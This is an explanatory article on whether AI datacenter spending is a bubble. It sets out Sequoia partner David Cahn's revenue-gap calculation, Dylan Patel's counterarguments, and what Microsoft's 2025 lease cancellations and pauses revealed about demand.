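# Dylan Patel on whether AI capital spending is a bubble

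## What was the bubble claim, and who is Dylan Patel to answer it?

Dylan Patel is the founder and chief executive of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chips and the datacenters that house them. In 2024 and 2025 he argued that demand for AI justified the enormous sums technology companies were spending on computing equipment. Many investors and commentators disagreed. They saw far more money going into datacenters than coming back from customers, and some called the spending a bubble.

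Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it expects to use for years. In AI, these are mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the dominant seller. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that run computing at the largest scale, mainly Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Buyers use the chips for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers.

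Run-rate revenue is a company's revenue for its latest month or quarter, scaled up to a full year, so a firm that had $100 million in revenue last month has a run-rate of $1.2 billion. The measure suits fast-growing companies, but it assumes that the latest period will repeat. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates, less its capex. It can shrink while reported profit stays healthy, because accountants spread the cost of a datacenter over its years of use (depreciation), even though the company pays upfront. At a conference in October 2026, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said that Meta and Google were using up large amounts of free cash flow to build for AI (Li Jia, *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, 2026).

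"Bubble" can mean that shares cost more than any plausible future profit would justify, that spending on datacenters fails to earn back its cost, or that finished capacity stands idle because nobody wants to rent it. These problems don't always occur together. A datacenter can run full and still lose money if competition has pushed the hourly price of renting a chip too low, and investors can overpay for Nvidia's shares while the companies that buy its chips do well. So proof that every chip is in use would rule out idle capacity, but it wouldn't show that the chips will repay their cost.

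### Cahn's calculation

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked whether AI capital spending would pay for itself. He first worked out an answer in September 2023, in *AI's $200B Question*. He repeated the calculation in June 2024, the week Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, and the new total gave *AI's $600B Question* its title.

The 2024 calculation starts with Nvidia's run-rate revenue from datacenter chips, which was forecast to be about $150 billion at the end of that year. Cahn doubled it to $300 billion because GPUs make up only about half the cost of owning and running a datacenter, with the rest going on things like energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubled the result to $600 billion to allow a 50% gross margin for the company that rents the chips from a cloud provider and sells an AI product with them. To keep that margin,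 the company can spend only half its revenue on computing, so $300 billion of computing has to bring in $600 billion of sales.

| Step | September 2023 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's run-rate datacenter revenue | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Doubled for the rest of the datacenter | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Doubled for the cloud customer's margin | $200 billion | $600 billion |
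| AI revenue that Cahn assumed | about $71 billion | about $73 billion, plus a few more companies |
| The "hole" | $125 billion or more | $500 billion |

Cahn found the hole by subtracting what AI might plausibly be earning. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. That comes to $70 billion, and OpenAI's reported $3.4 billion adds little. Cahn allowed for a few more companies and put the hole at $500 billion. He had called the company figures dummy assumptions in 2023 and meant them to be generous.

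Both doublings are rough. Some commenters challenged the doubling for datacenter costs, and Cahn replied in a footnote that Nvidia had arrived at the same ratio in its October 2023 presentation to analysts. More recent figures are fairly close to it. In 2026 Goldman Sachs assumed $80,500 for each of Nvidia's Rubin chips including its share of the server, 3 kilowatts of power per chip, $15 million per megawatt of datacenter and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power supply. That comes to around $55,000 to $65,000 per chip for the datacenter and power supply, or a multiplier of 1.7 to 1.8, excluding electricity bills.

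The margin is less certain. Cahn's 2023 calculation included no profit for the cloud provider, and he noted that the total would rise if it earned one. By 2026 he was describing the same 50% as the combined margin of the hyperscaler and the AI company. Either way, it is an assumption about what these businesses need to earn, and the total is sensitive to it. At a 30% margin, $300 billion of computing would need only about $430 billion of sales.

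News coverage soon misreported the $600 billion as revenue the AI industry must earn every year. Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole working life. Tom's Hardware made the mistake in its headline, *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*, and TechSpot made it a few paragraphs before correctly describing the 2023 figure as lifetime revenue. Cahn wrote "lifetime revenue" in 2023 but left the phrase out of the 2024 article, which probably added to the confusion. Cahn (2026) explained the point again in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, when the same method gave him $1.5 trillion.

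Most hyperscalers depreciate AI equipment over five years, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. If the chips earn their $600 billion evenly over that period, one year's purchases need to bring in $120 billion a year. The industry would need $600 billion every year only after companies had bought at the same pace for five years and had five annual batches of chips at work at once. The $500 billion hole has the same limitation, because Cahn compared one year of AI revenue with a requirement spread over several years. If his $73 billion is compared with $120 billion a year instead, the gap for that batch of chips is about $50 billion.

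That is still a gap, and the comparison makes the industry look better than it was, because it ignores what earlier purchases had yet to earn and because most of the $73 billion was Cahn's own generous guess. OpenAI had most of the actual AI revenue, and it was taking in $3.4 billion. The misreading exaggerates how soon the money had to arrive, but Cahn was right that in mid-2024 there was very little sign of it.

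Cahn also thought the chip market was turning. In late 2023 startups had been struggling to get GPUs, but by June 2024 most people he spoke with could get them after a reasonable wait. Meanwhile, large cloud companies were stockpiling them. These companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's datacenter revenue in its fourth quarter, and Cahn put Microsoft alone at roughly 22% of Nvidia's revenue. He expected one last surge of orders for Nvidia's next chip, the B100, and then a fall in demand once the stockpiles had grown large enough.

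His critics compared GPUs to railroads, arguing that once the tracks were built, the trains and towns would follow. Cahn agreed with much of this, but he saw two differences. The owner of the tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge high prices because there is room for only so many lines. Computing by the hour is closer to a commodity, and new AI clouds kept entering the market, so he expected competition to push prices down towards the cost of running the machines, as it does for airlines. Chips also age much faster than tracks. The B100 was to offer 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor, the H100, for 25% more money, or twice the computing per dollar. Cahn concluded that buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years.

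The revenue required depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Tunguz calculated that $431 billion of AI capex requires $180 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts five years, or $276 billion a year if it lasts three, assuming a 60% gross margin and 5% borrowing costs.

Cahn still expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value, and he thought that a glut of cheap computing would help the startups he invests in. But he doubted that the people buying the chips would be the ones to profit, and he expected the losses to fall mainly on the investors who had paid for the glut, as they had in the railroad manias. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs was harsher, doubting that the technology could do anything valuable enough. "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" he asked, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that July. Patel disagreed mostly with the kind of argument that Cahn made.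 He did not accept that missing revenue pointed to a bubble, because revenue arrives well after the spending that produces it.

### Patel and SemiAnalysis

Patel has no degree in semiconductors. He grew up in rural Georgia, where his parents ran a motel, and got into hardware through internet forums after his Xbox broke. He later simulated hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires for a financial company, and started SemiAnalysis on his own in 2020. In October 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that the firm had a staff of 14. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he told Sequoia Capital, Cahn's firm, that the staff had reached 90 by 2026, including many engineers and many former hedge-fund employees.

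The newsletter made SemiAnalysis known, but the firm's main business is selling data. Its most relevant product for the bubble question is the *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 6,000 sites and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. Analysts follow each site from bare land to working machines. Property records and permits show who is assembling land, often long before any announcement. Satellite images then show grading, foundations and steel, and later the generators and cooling plant, whose size indicates how much computing the building can hold. Utility filings and freedom-of-information requests show when the power comes on.

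SemiAnalysis keeps the details for paying clients, but the research organization Epoch AI does similar work publicly. Its researchers use free, low-resolution images to find out when land was cleared and roofs were built. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each in sharper images, and use a model to estimate the building's computing power from those counts. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that public lists of datacenters vary in completeness and accuracy, so images offer an independent check.

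SemiAnalysis compares this with evidence from the supply chain. Its staff follow the makers of servers, components, cables and chipmaking tools to estimate how many AI chips each company will receive, then multiply by the power each chip draws. A hundred thousand chips at 3 kilowatts apiece need 300 megawatts. If a company's sites cannot supply that much, it will have to delay installing the chips or rent space elsewhere.

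Outsiders cannot easily check the results. In 2026, after reports that half of that year's US datacenters faced cancellation, SemiAnalysis wrote that its forecast of what hyperscalers in North America would build for themselves by the end of the year had moved by only about 1% in six months. That steadiness is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the forecast was correct. The data's usefulness also depends on what "bubble" means. They are good evidence of how much capacity is being built and who has rented it, but much weaker evidence of whether end customers will pay enough to cover the cost. Patel, like everyone else, has to use his judgment on that question.

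His customers are largely the companies he writes about. In the 2024 interview, he said that almost every hyperscaler bought the firm's data, as did many chip companies and investors. SemiAnalysis also lists neoclouds, private equity firms and government agencies as customers. Customers use the data to watch competitors, plan supply and choose investments. These relationships give Patel unusual access. He interrupted the interview to take a call from Nvidia about its chips and margins.

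It also gives him a stake in the boom. According to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), SemiAnalysis expected revenue of more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and a collapse in AI building would presumably hurt its sales along with its customers'. But hedge funds also make money when shares fall, and a forecast biased in the builders' favor would be worth little to them. And Patel does publish bad news about his clients. Several days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised SemiAnalysis on stage in March 2026, Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Abram Brown's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (The Information, 2026).

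His own investments are harder to dismiss. Wallstreetcn reported that he held shares in about 20 startups and had formed a vehicle to raise money for Fluidstack, a cloud provider that SemiAnalysis rated Gold in its ranking of such companies. A former employee, Wei Zhou, alleges in a lawsuit that Patel told him to put inside information about Fluidstack into the firm's research and fired him when he refused. In a countersuit, Patel blames the firing on Zhou's conduct, which he says included turning up drunk to work. Prime Intellect, another company Patel had invested in, got only a Bronze rating.

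SemiAnalysis moved closer to investing in 2026. In early June it reported that co-packaged optics, which place optical links right beside the chip, would not reach mass production until 2028 or 2029, and shares in optical companies fell sharply. By the end of the month it had teamed up with the fund company Tema on an optics fund, and critics accused it of being both player and referee, according to TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底* (2026). Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) records that a private fund called SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US securities regulator on July 29. Both funds came well after Patel first took up the bubble question in 2024, when his conflict of interest came mainly from who was buying his data.

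## Why did Patel say that missing revenue did not prove a bubble?

In the interviews where Patel discussed the bubble at length, he never took up Cahn's calculation. The closest he came was a joke in Invest Like The Best's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2025). He ranked people by how much they believed in AI and put "the Sequoia guy who thinks AI has been a bubble since 2023" one step above a man at a power utility. Nobody brought up the calculation when Patel appeared on Sequoia Capital's own podcast in 2026. But interviewers kept asking where all the revenue was, which was the question behind Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*.

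Patel gave five answers across three podcasts. In October 2024 he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel alongside Jon Y, who runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel about chips and business history. That December he joined the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner for BG2's *AI Semiconductor Landscape feat. Dylan Patel*. In September 2025 Patrick O'Shaughnessy interviewed him on Invest Like the Best.

### Revenue arrives late

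Dwarkesh Patel asked how much revenue the AI industry would need by 2025 to keep growing. Dylan Patel said it didn't matter, because revenue should be compared with spending from earlier years. A lab needs a cluster (a large group of linked chips) to train a model, and it can't sell anything until it has the model. Customers then take time to find uses for the model. By his rough timetable, about $10 billion went into a cluster for OpenAI in 2023 and early 2024, OpenAI trained a model on it in mid-2024, and the revenue would follow in 2025 and 2026. That revenue had to justify the $10 billion, not the far larger sums that companies would be spending by then.

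His evidence was OpenAI's GPT-4, which he said had cost about $500 million to train and had brought in billions. OpenAI was still losing money because it was already paying for a much more expensive successor. The comparison leaves out the cost of running GPT-4 for customers, but at the profit margins Patel later gave for Microsoft, the model would still have earned back its training cost.

This example of the lag between spending and revenue uses invented numbers, not Patel's. Suppose companies spend 10, 30 and 90 in successive years, and each year's spending brings in 1.5 times that amount in revenue, split equally over the following two years.

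| Year | Spending | Revenue if all three sums pay off | Revenue if the last 90 earns nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 67.5 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 195 | 60 |

In year three, revenue is 30 and spending is 90, even though every earlier investment is paying off. So Patel was right that such a gap doesn't prove a bubble. But the two revenue columns are identical until year four. If the 90 spent in year three earns nothing, the companies lose 70 overall, because the first two rounds made a profit of only 20. GPT-4's success was therefore weak evidence about whether its successors would be profitable.

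Jon Y objected that the whole case depended on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and would be void if the model failed to impress people. Dwarkesh Patel thought the investment would probably pay off, but he pointed out that each new generation needed about 100 times the investment of the last, so revenue had to grow exponentially too. Patel had "tremendous belief" in the GPT-5 generation but was less sure about what came after it.

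He also thought companies could stop spending partway through a buildout. By his rough numbers, servers account for about 80% of the cost of owning and running a cluster, with the building and power at about 10% each. A company can therefore commit to buildings years ahead and put off buying most of the chips. If AI disappointed, the big companies would have enough datacenters for three to five years. They could limit their losses by not buying more chips, though they would still have paid for the ones they already owned.

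On BG2, one of the hosts said that if spending was going to grow by 30% a year, AI revenue had to grow at something like that rate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told the podcast a week earlier that his purchases would depend on the revenue he expected that year and over the next couple of years. Patel agreed that revenue mattered in the end, but said companies were definitely spending ahead of it.

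### Pascal's wager

Patel used Pascal's wager to explain why technology companies were willing to risk overspending. The wager holds that it is safer to believe in God, because a believer who is wrong loses little, while an unbeliever who is wrong goes to hell. A technology company that overspent by $20 billion or $50 billion would annoy its shareholders, but one that underspent might lose its place among the world's largest companies. Patel noted that the list changes a lot from decade to decade.

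Patel first said that Nadella had made this point "word for word" to investors, then credited it to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The second attribution was correct. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Pichai as saying on a 2024 earnings call that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting.

One of the BG2 hosts replied that if this was the reason for spending, overshooting became more likely. That is hard to dispute, because if five companies each build enough to serve 40% of a market, together they have built enough for twice the market, even if each decision made sense on its own. Patel nearly conceded this in September 2025 while discussing Britain's railway boom, when he said that with ten people trying to build at once, "you're obviously going to overbuild at some point."

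Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* took the objection further. Cahn asked readers to imagine that they controlled the world's only AI company and knew that AI would change the world as much as the internet had. He thought they would take their time, waiting for some revenue, seeing how the liquid cooling performed and putting new power plants in the right places. On this view, much of the hurry comes from fear of competitors, so the pace of building is poor evidence of how much computing customers want.

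The wager also works best when little money is at stake. In 2025 Patel said investors were frightened because earning no return on $500 billion of spending would be much more serious than earning none on $50 billion.

### Returns at the biggest companies

Patel also argued that the spending was already paying off. In October 2024 he noted that return on invested capital had risen since 2022 at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This measure is a company's operating profit after tax divided by the money invested in the business. He took the rise as clear evidence that their investment in AI had been fruitful.

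Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Dylan Patel meant the return on AI in particular. Dylan Patel's figures covered whole companies, and he acknowledged that things other than AI had affected them. Jon Y called the measure "super messy."

This is probably the weakest of the five arguments. Several of these companies had a poor 2022 and then cut a lot of jobs, which would have raised their returns even without AI. Depreciation on a new datacenter starts only when the equipment goes into use, so profits in 2024 did not yet reflect much of the cost of the boom. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Patel's own point about the lag, because if revenue arrives a year or two after the spending, returns in 2024 mostly reflect older and much smaller investments.

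Patel's argument still has some merit, because counting only revenue from chatbots and similar products misses money that AI earns elsewhere. Patel told BG2 that Google's search and advertising were two of the largest AI-driven businesses in the world, and that Google had been running transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in search since 2018 or 2019. If better models persuade more people to click on advertisements, the gain shows up as advertising revenue. Cahn's generous allowance of $10 billion each for Google and Meta may cover some of this, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of their advertising revenue comes from AI.

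### The cost of longer answers

By December 2024, Patel had a newer argument, about how much computing each answer would need. OpenAI had recently released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text, and companies usually charge software developers by the token. In Patel's example, a programmer asks for some code and gets back about 1,000 tokens. An ordinary model writes only those tokens, but o1 first writes about 10,000 others, most of which the user never sees.

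Each token also costs more to produce when a model reasons. To generate a token, the model uses stored results from all the earlier tokens (the KV cache), which take up memory. As the reasoning gets longer, each user needs more memory, so fewer users fit on a server. Patel's example was Llama 405B, a large model that Meta had made freely available. An Nvidia server costing about $300,000 could handle more than 256 ordinary requests at once, but only a quarter or a fifth as many with reasoning. Each token therefore costs four to five times as much, and a reasoning query uses ten times as many tokens, so the query costs 40 to 50 times as much.

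This was excellent for chip sellers, but its value to the companies buying chips depended on what customers would pay. Patel put Microsoft's inference revenue at about $10 billion a year, with a gross margin of 50% to 70% depending on how one treats OpenAI's share of the profits. Serving those sales therefore cost Microsoft $3 billion to $5 billion. At those margins, a query that sells for 1 cent costs 0.3 to 0.5 cents to answer. If reasoning multiplied that cost by 50, the query would cost 15 to 25 cents, which would eliminate the profit unless prices rose enormously.

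Patel thought customers would pay because o1 could do work that earlier models couldn't. If a model raises the productivity of a developer earning $300,000 a year by 20%, it is worth about $60,000 a year, which buys a lot of queries. Patel agreed with one of the hosts that a company automating huge numbers of customer-service calls would want to spend as little as possible on each.

He also said that three months of Nvidia's shipments, all running a small model called Llama 7B, could supply everyone on Earth with 100 tokens a minute, then immediately changed the figure to 100 a second. If people were going to use models of that quality, he said, "we've so overbuilt, it's not even funny." His first figure was probably right. He had told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia made close to 6 million Hopper chips over two years, or about 750,000 a quarter. To supply 8 billion people with 100 tokens a second,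 each chip would have to produce over a million tokens a second. At 100 a minute, each chip would have to produce about 18,000 a second, which is plausible for such a small model. Even the slower rate supports his point that the boom depends on customers who want large, expensive models.

In Versolexis's transcript *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens*, from the spring of 2026, Patel said that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown from $9 billion to between $35 billion and $40 billion while its computing had grown much less. He estimated its gross margin at 72% or more, compared with the 30-something percent in leaked documents from the start of the year. These are his estimates for one unusually successful company, but they count against the worry that heavier use of computing would eliminate the profit.

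### From profits to debt

Patel's last argument was about where the money came from. Sceptics often compared Nvidia with Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom and whose shares collapsed after 2000. Gerstner said on BG2 that Cisco's shares had peaked at around 120 times annual earnings, then fallen to nearer 30 times while its earnings also fell. Nvidia was trading at only 30 times earnings before any such fall.

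That is less reassuring if the earnings are at a peak. Later in the episode, Gerstner described memory chips as a boom-or-bust business whose shares trade at very low multiples of earnings, and said investors try to sell those shares near the top.

Patel's own distinction, based on how customers paid, was better. Many of Cisco's customers had bought their equipment with borrowed money, hoping that traffic would come. Nvidia's biggest customers were among the most profitable companies in history and were paying out of their cash flow. CoreWeave did borrow, but it had contracts with Microsoft to support its debt. If demand disappoints, a company that spends its profits can stop, and its shareholders take the loss, whereas a company that has borrowed still owes its lenders, and if it fails, the losses spread to them.

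"This is not debt financed yet," Patel had said in October 2024, and he expected much more money to come in. Private investment in AI had reached $55 billion to $60 billion so far that year, compared with his estimate of $150 billion a year during the dot-com boom. He saw no reason why this bubble shouldn't be bigger. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of investment, since telecom companies raised much of their money in public bond markets.

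Eleven months later, companies were starting to use outside money to pay for datacenters. Patel told Invest Like The Best that OpenAI had signed a $300 billion contract to rent computing from Oracle, which was much weaker financially than Google or Microsoft. Oracle would have to spend about $200 billion on datacenters and chips, and it was starting to borrow. If OpenAI paid in full, Oracle would make about $100 billion. If OpenAI couldn't, Oracle would be left with the equipment and the debt, although it would spend the money in stages. Even Meta, despite its large cash flow, was turning to outside investors for about $30 billion to build a datacenter in Louisiana.

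Patel put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at about $16 billion. He said computing cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, usually on a five-year contract, and OpenAI wanted at least 10 gigawatts. Ten gigawatts would cost $100 billion to $150 billion a year, or about six to nine times its revenue. The capacity would take years to build, so the full bill was not yet due, and OpenAI was growing fast. But the lag between spending and revenue, which had explained a gap of a few billion dollars, now had to explain a gap of around $100 billion a year. Patel said OpenAI could go bankrupt if the revenue didn't come.

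Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, or $10 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI built. Critics called this "round tripping," in which a supplier gives a customer money to spend on the supplier's own products, making sales look stronger than they are. Patel agreed that it was, to some extent. But a gigawatt cost about $50 billion to build, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. Nvidia's investment covered only $10 billion of the total, so OpenAI still had to find the other $40 billion elsewhere.

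Patel saw the deal mainly as a discount, in which Nvidia gave back about half of its gross profit on each sale and got OpenAI shares in return. This let Nvidia cut its prices without appearing to. His own figures put the amount given back at a little under 40% of gross profit, since Nvidia would make about $26 billion on $35 billion of sales at a 75% gross margin and give back $10 billion. Some of Nvidia's orders now depended on its own money. Nvidia had also guaranteed a CoreWeave cluster meant for short-term rentals, which Patel said CoreWeave would never have built without the guarantee.

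As plans grew and companies talked of 100 or even 250 gigawatts, Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, would justify the investment. Patel disagreed. He said software developers earn about $2 trillion a year worldwide, and AI that made them much more productive would be immensely valuable even without AGI. But at his rental prices, 100 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, at least half of those wages, and 250 gigawatts would cost more than all of them. Cahn's argument is stronger for plans on that scale, unless AI also does a great deal of work outside software.

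By 2026 even the richest companies wanted outside money. Patel told Sequoia Capital that Google had raised capital despite its profits and a stake in SpaceX that he valued at about $100 billion. He said Meta's shares had fallen sharply when it announced plans to do the same. He expected all the big companies to follow, through debt or new shares, and said the flow of money would have to slow at some point.

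### Bubbles that build things

Patel was not denying that there was a bubble. When Jon Y called the borrowing of the 1990s disastrous for the companies involved, Patel agreed, but said it had produced a great deal: "You've got to blow a bubble to get real stuff to be built." The telecom companies went bankrupt, but the internet later used the fiber they left in the ground.

Jon Y said investors had also invested heavily in optical technology and microscopic machines in the 1990s, and those fields had not recovered since the money dried up in 2002 or 2003. A crash, he argued, could stall AI for two decades in the same way. Patel replied that shares in Lumen, which was laying fiber for Microsoft, had just quadrupled, but he called their performance between 2002 and 2024 "horrible" when Jon Y asked about it.

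In September 2025, Patel distinguished bubbles in worthless things, such as tulips, from bubbles in useful things, such as railways and fiber, where investors built too much. He counted AI among the useful things and thought its boom had room to continue. He said Britain had spent roughly 6% of its national income on railways for about a decade, and America was spending a far smaller share on AI.

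He also told Invest Like The Best, "If the models don't improve, yes, we will overbuild." If that happened after another year of building, he expected a recession in the United States and probably in Taiwan and South Korea. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that even if models kept improving, the boom could turn if the amount of useful work they could do grew more slowly than the supply of computing.

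## What did Microsoft's cancelled leases show?

In early 2025 Microsoft seemed to have decided that the supply of computing was outpacing demand. On February 21 analysts at TD Cowen, an American brokerage, reported that Microsoft had cancelled US datacenter leases totaling "a couple of hundred megawatts." They learned this from contacts in the supply chain, not from Microsoft. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that the analysts also found Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire, walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each and stopped converting preliminary agreements into leases.

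The analysts first guessed that Microsoft had too much capacity on the way, though they stressed that this was only their interpretation. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell, since fewer datacenters would need less power. Three days later, the same analysts offered another explanation, that OpenAI was turning to other providers, including Oracle. They called the overall effect on demand for leased datacenters "net neutral."

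On March 26 TD Cowen gave a much larger estimate, that Microsoft had abandoned 2 gigawatts of projects in six months (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). The analysts blamed an oversupply relative to Microsoft's current demand forecast, and said the main cause was Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. Google was taking over the capacity abroad, and Meta was taking it over in the United States.

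These explanations are compatible. Until January 2025 Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so it had to plan for OpenAI's growth as well as its own. It then let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere, keeping only a right of first refusal. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Microsoft had been "eating for two", making deals in case it had to pay for everything OpenAI wanted, and was now dropping them. On that reading, Microsoft could have too much capacity on order even if worldwide demand was unchanged.

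Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its plans in some areas, but would still spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending that June. This didn't contradict TD Cowen, because giving up a site today mostly reduces spending in later years, when the building would have been ready for chips. Microsoft had already said its spending would grow more slowly after June and shift from new construction to servers, according to a Bloomberg report reposted on SemiWiki.

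In April Microsoft admitted to some of the pullback when Noelle Walsh, who runs its datacenters, said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects. Fortune (2025) reported that local officials in Licking County, Ohio, were disappointed to lose one of them for the time being. Bloomberg found other halted or delayed projects in Indonesia, Britain, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin, according to The Decoder.

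Microsoft was short of computing capacity when it cancelled the leases. Before TD Cowen's first report, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had told investors that demand exceeded available capacity, and Nadella had expected supply to start matching demand later in the fiscal year, according to ITPro's *Data center constraints pinch as Microsoft reports soaring AI demand*. The AI critic Ed Zitron suggested in *Power Cut* that Microsoft might have a shortage at the time but soon wouldn't, so it had no need to expand further. The Decoder noted that Nadella had recently predicted an oversupply of computing in the coming years, which gave Zitron's view some support.

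### How firm were the commitments?

Patel's answer depended on what kind of agreements Microsoft had dropped. A company that wants to rent a datacenter often starts with a letter of intent, which reserves the space during negotiations with the developer but doesn't commit the company to take it. A pre-lease commits the company to rent a building that isn't ready yet, and the developer can use that commitment to help finance construction. In a self-build, the hyperscaler buys the land, arranges the power and puts up the building itself. With no landlord, it can stop when it likes, but it has already paid for the work done so far.

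Letters of intent can therefore make demand look larger than it is. If a company needs 200 megawatts and signs letters for five sites of that size, it has reserved a gigawatt. When it chooses one site and drops the others, it appears to have cancelled 800 megawatts, although its needs haven't changed. Until then, the letters may also keep rivals away from the other four sites.

TBPN Digest's *Microsoft cancels hundreds of megawatts of AI data center leases* (2025) summarized the explanation Patel gave in February. Microsoft had leased aggressively in 2023 and the first half of 2024, taking a large share of the capacity of QTS, a developer owned by Blackstone. Its total pre-leased capacity then stopped growing in the second half of 2024. Meanwhile, industry contacts had passed on rumors that Microsoft was freezing the market by signing non-binding letters for many campuses. If Microsoft built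 everything on its schedule, it would still have more capacity than any other hyperscaler had contracted.

On April 28, Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) argued in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* that the market had misunderstood the 2 gigawatts, which covered only letters of intent. Microsoft still had about 5 gigawatts of binding pre-leases, due to start operating between 2025 and 2028. It had signed more than 60% of all new leased capacity from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, and in June 2024 its pre-leases exceeded those of the four other major hyperscalers combined. By this account, Microsoft had stopped adding contracts but was keeping most of those it had.

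The episode involved existing leases as well as letters. Reuters' first version of *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* said that TD Cowen had also found deferrals and cancellations of existing leases in the previous month. Redmondmag's *Analysts Warn of AI Cooling with Microsoft Cancellation of AI Datacenter Leases* (2025) said that Microsoft had left the contracts covered in the February report by treating delays in supplying power as a breach by the datacenter operators. TD Cowen said Meta had used the same tactic when it was winding down its metaverse projects. So a tenant that changes its mind can sometimes get out of a binding lease, at least if the developer is running late.

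TBPN Digest noted that generators and transformers routinely arrived nine to twelve months late, so Microsoft may have cancelled some leases because its landlords were behind schedule. The cancelled leases totalled only a couple of hundred megawatts, about 4% of the 5 gigawatts that remained. Patel was probably right that the firm contracts were mostly intact.

Patel and his colleagues reported that Microsoft had walked away from "significantly more than 2GW" of non-binding agreements over two quarters. In mid-2024 it had been in talks with virtually every datacenter vendor, but it had since stopped signing new leases altogether. They thought the freeze would matter only from 2027, because existing contracts covered the years before that.

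They were more concerned about the datacenters Microsoft was building for itself. It had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of projects that were due to open in 2025 and 2026, including several campuses that already had power and permits. Workers were still making slight progress, but Microsoft had stopped putting up the buildings and had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. Late landlords cannot explain the freeze, because Microsoft was not leasing these datacenters. Its habit of reserving more sites than it needed cannot explain it either, because it had already chosen these sites and started work.

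The article's subtitle mentions OpenAI's shift to other suppliers and weak adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. SemiAnalysis kept its full explanation for paying subscribers, so other readers can't tell how much weight it gave to each. The weighting matters because OpenAI's shift would only have moved demand elsewhere, while a lack of interest in Copilot among office workers would mean that some of the expected demand had never appeared.

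Patel had good evidence against an industry-wide glut, but he hadn't disproved what TD Cowen wrote in March. Its analysts had compared Microsoft's capacity with Microsoft's own forecast, and Microsoft presumably did expect to need less than it had planned, since it stopped work on sites that had power and permits. TD Cowen had also reported that Google and Meta were taking over the space, so the mistake was to treat Microsoft's surplus as an industry-wide one.

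Rivals' eagerness to take the sites is weaker evidence about final demand. They may have had customers waiting, or they may have built because they were afraid not to, which is Patel's version of Pascal's wager. OpenAI's move also changed who would bear the loss if demand fell short. Microsoft could have covered it from its profits, whereas Oracle was starting to borrow for its OpenAI contract.

### "The Big Pause"

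By November 2025 SemiAnalysis no longer said that the implications were less gloomy than they seemed, at least for Microsoft. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) called the episode "The Big Pause" and described it as a serious mistake. They now estimated that Microsoft had paused more than 3.5 gigawatts that it would otherwise have built by 2028. The April figure of 1.5 gigawatts had covered only Microsoft's own projects due in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's share of the hyperscalers' pre-leased capacity had fallen from over 60% at its peak to below 25%.

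The sites Microsoft gave up in Phoenix, the Nordic countries, India and elsewhere went to Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon and others. Ontiveros and colleagues blamed Microsoft's "lack of belief in AI," but their account suggests that it was also too slow. The first phase of its Wisconsin campus was still not running more than two years after Microsoft broke ground there. Oracle started its site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and began operating it in September 2025. Microsoft might have lost much of OpenAI's business even if it had never paused, because OpenAI wanted computing quickly.

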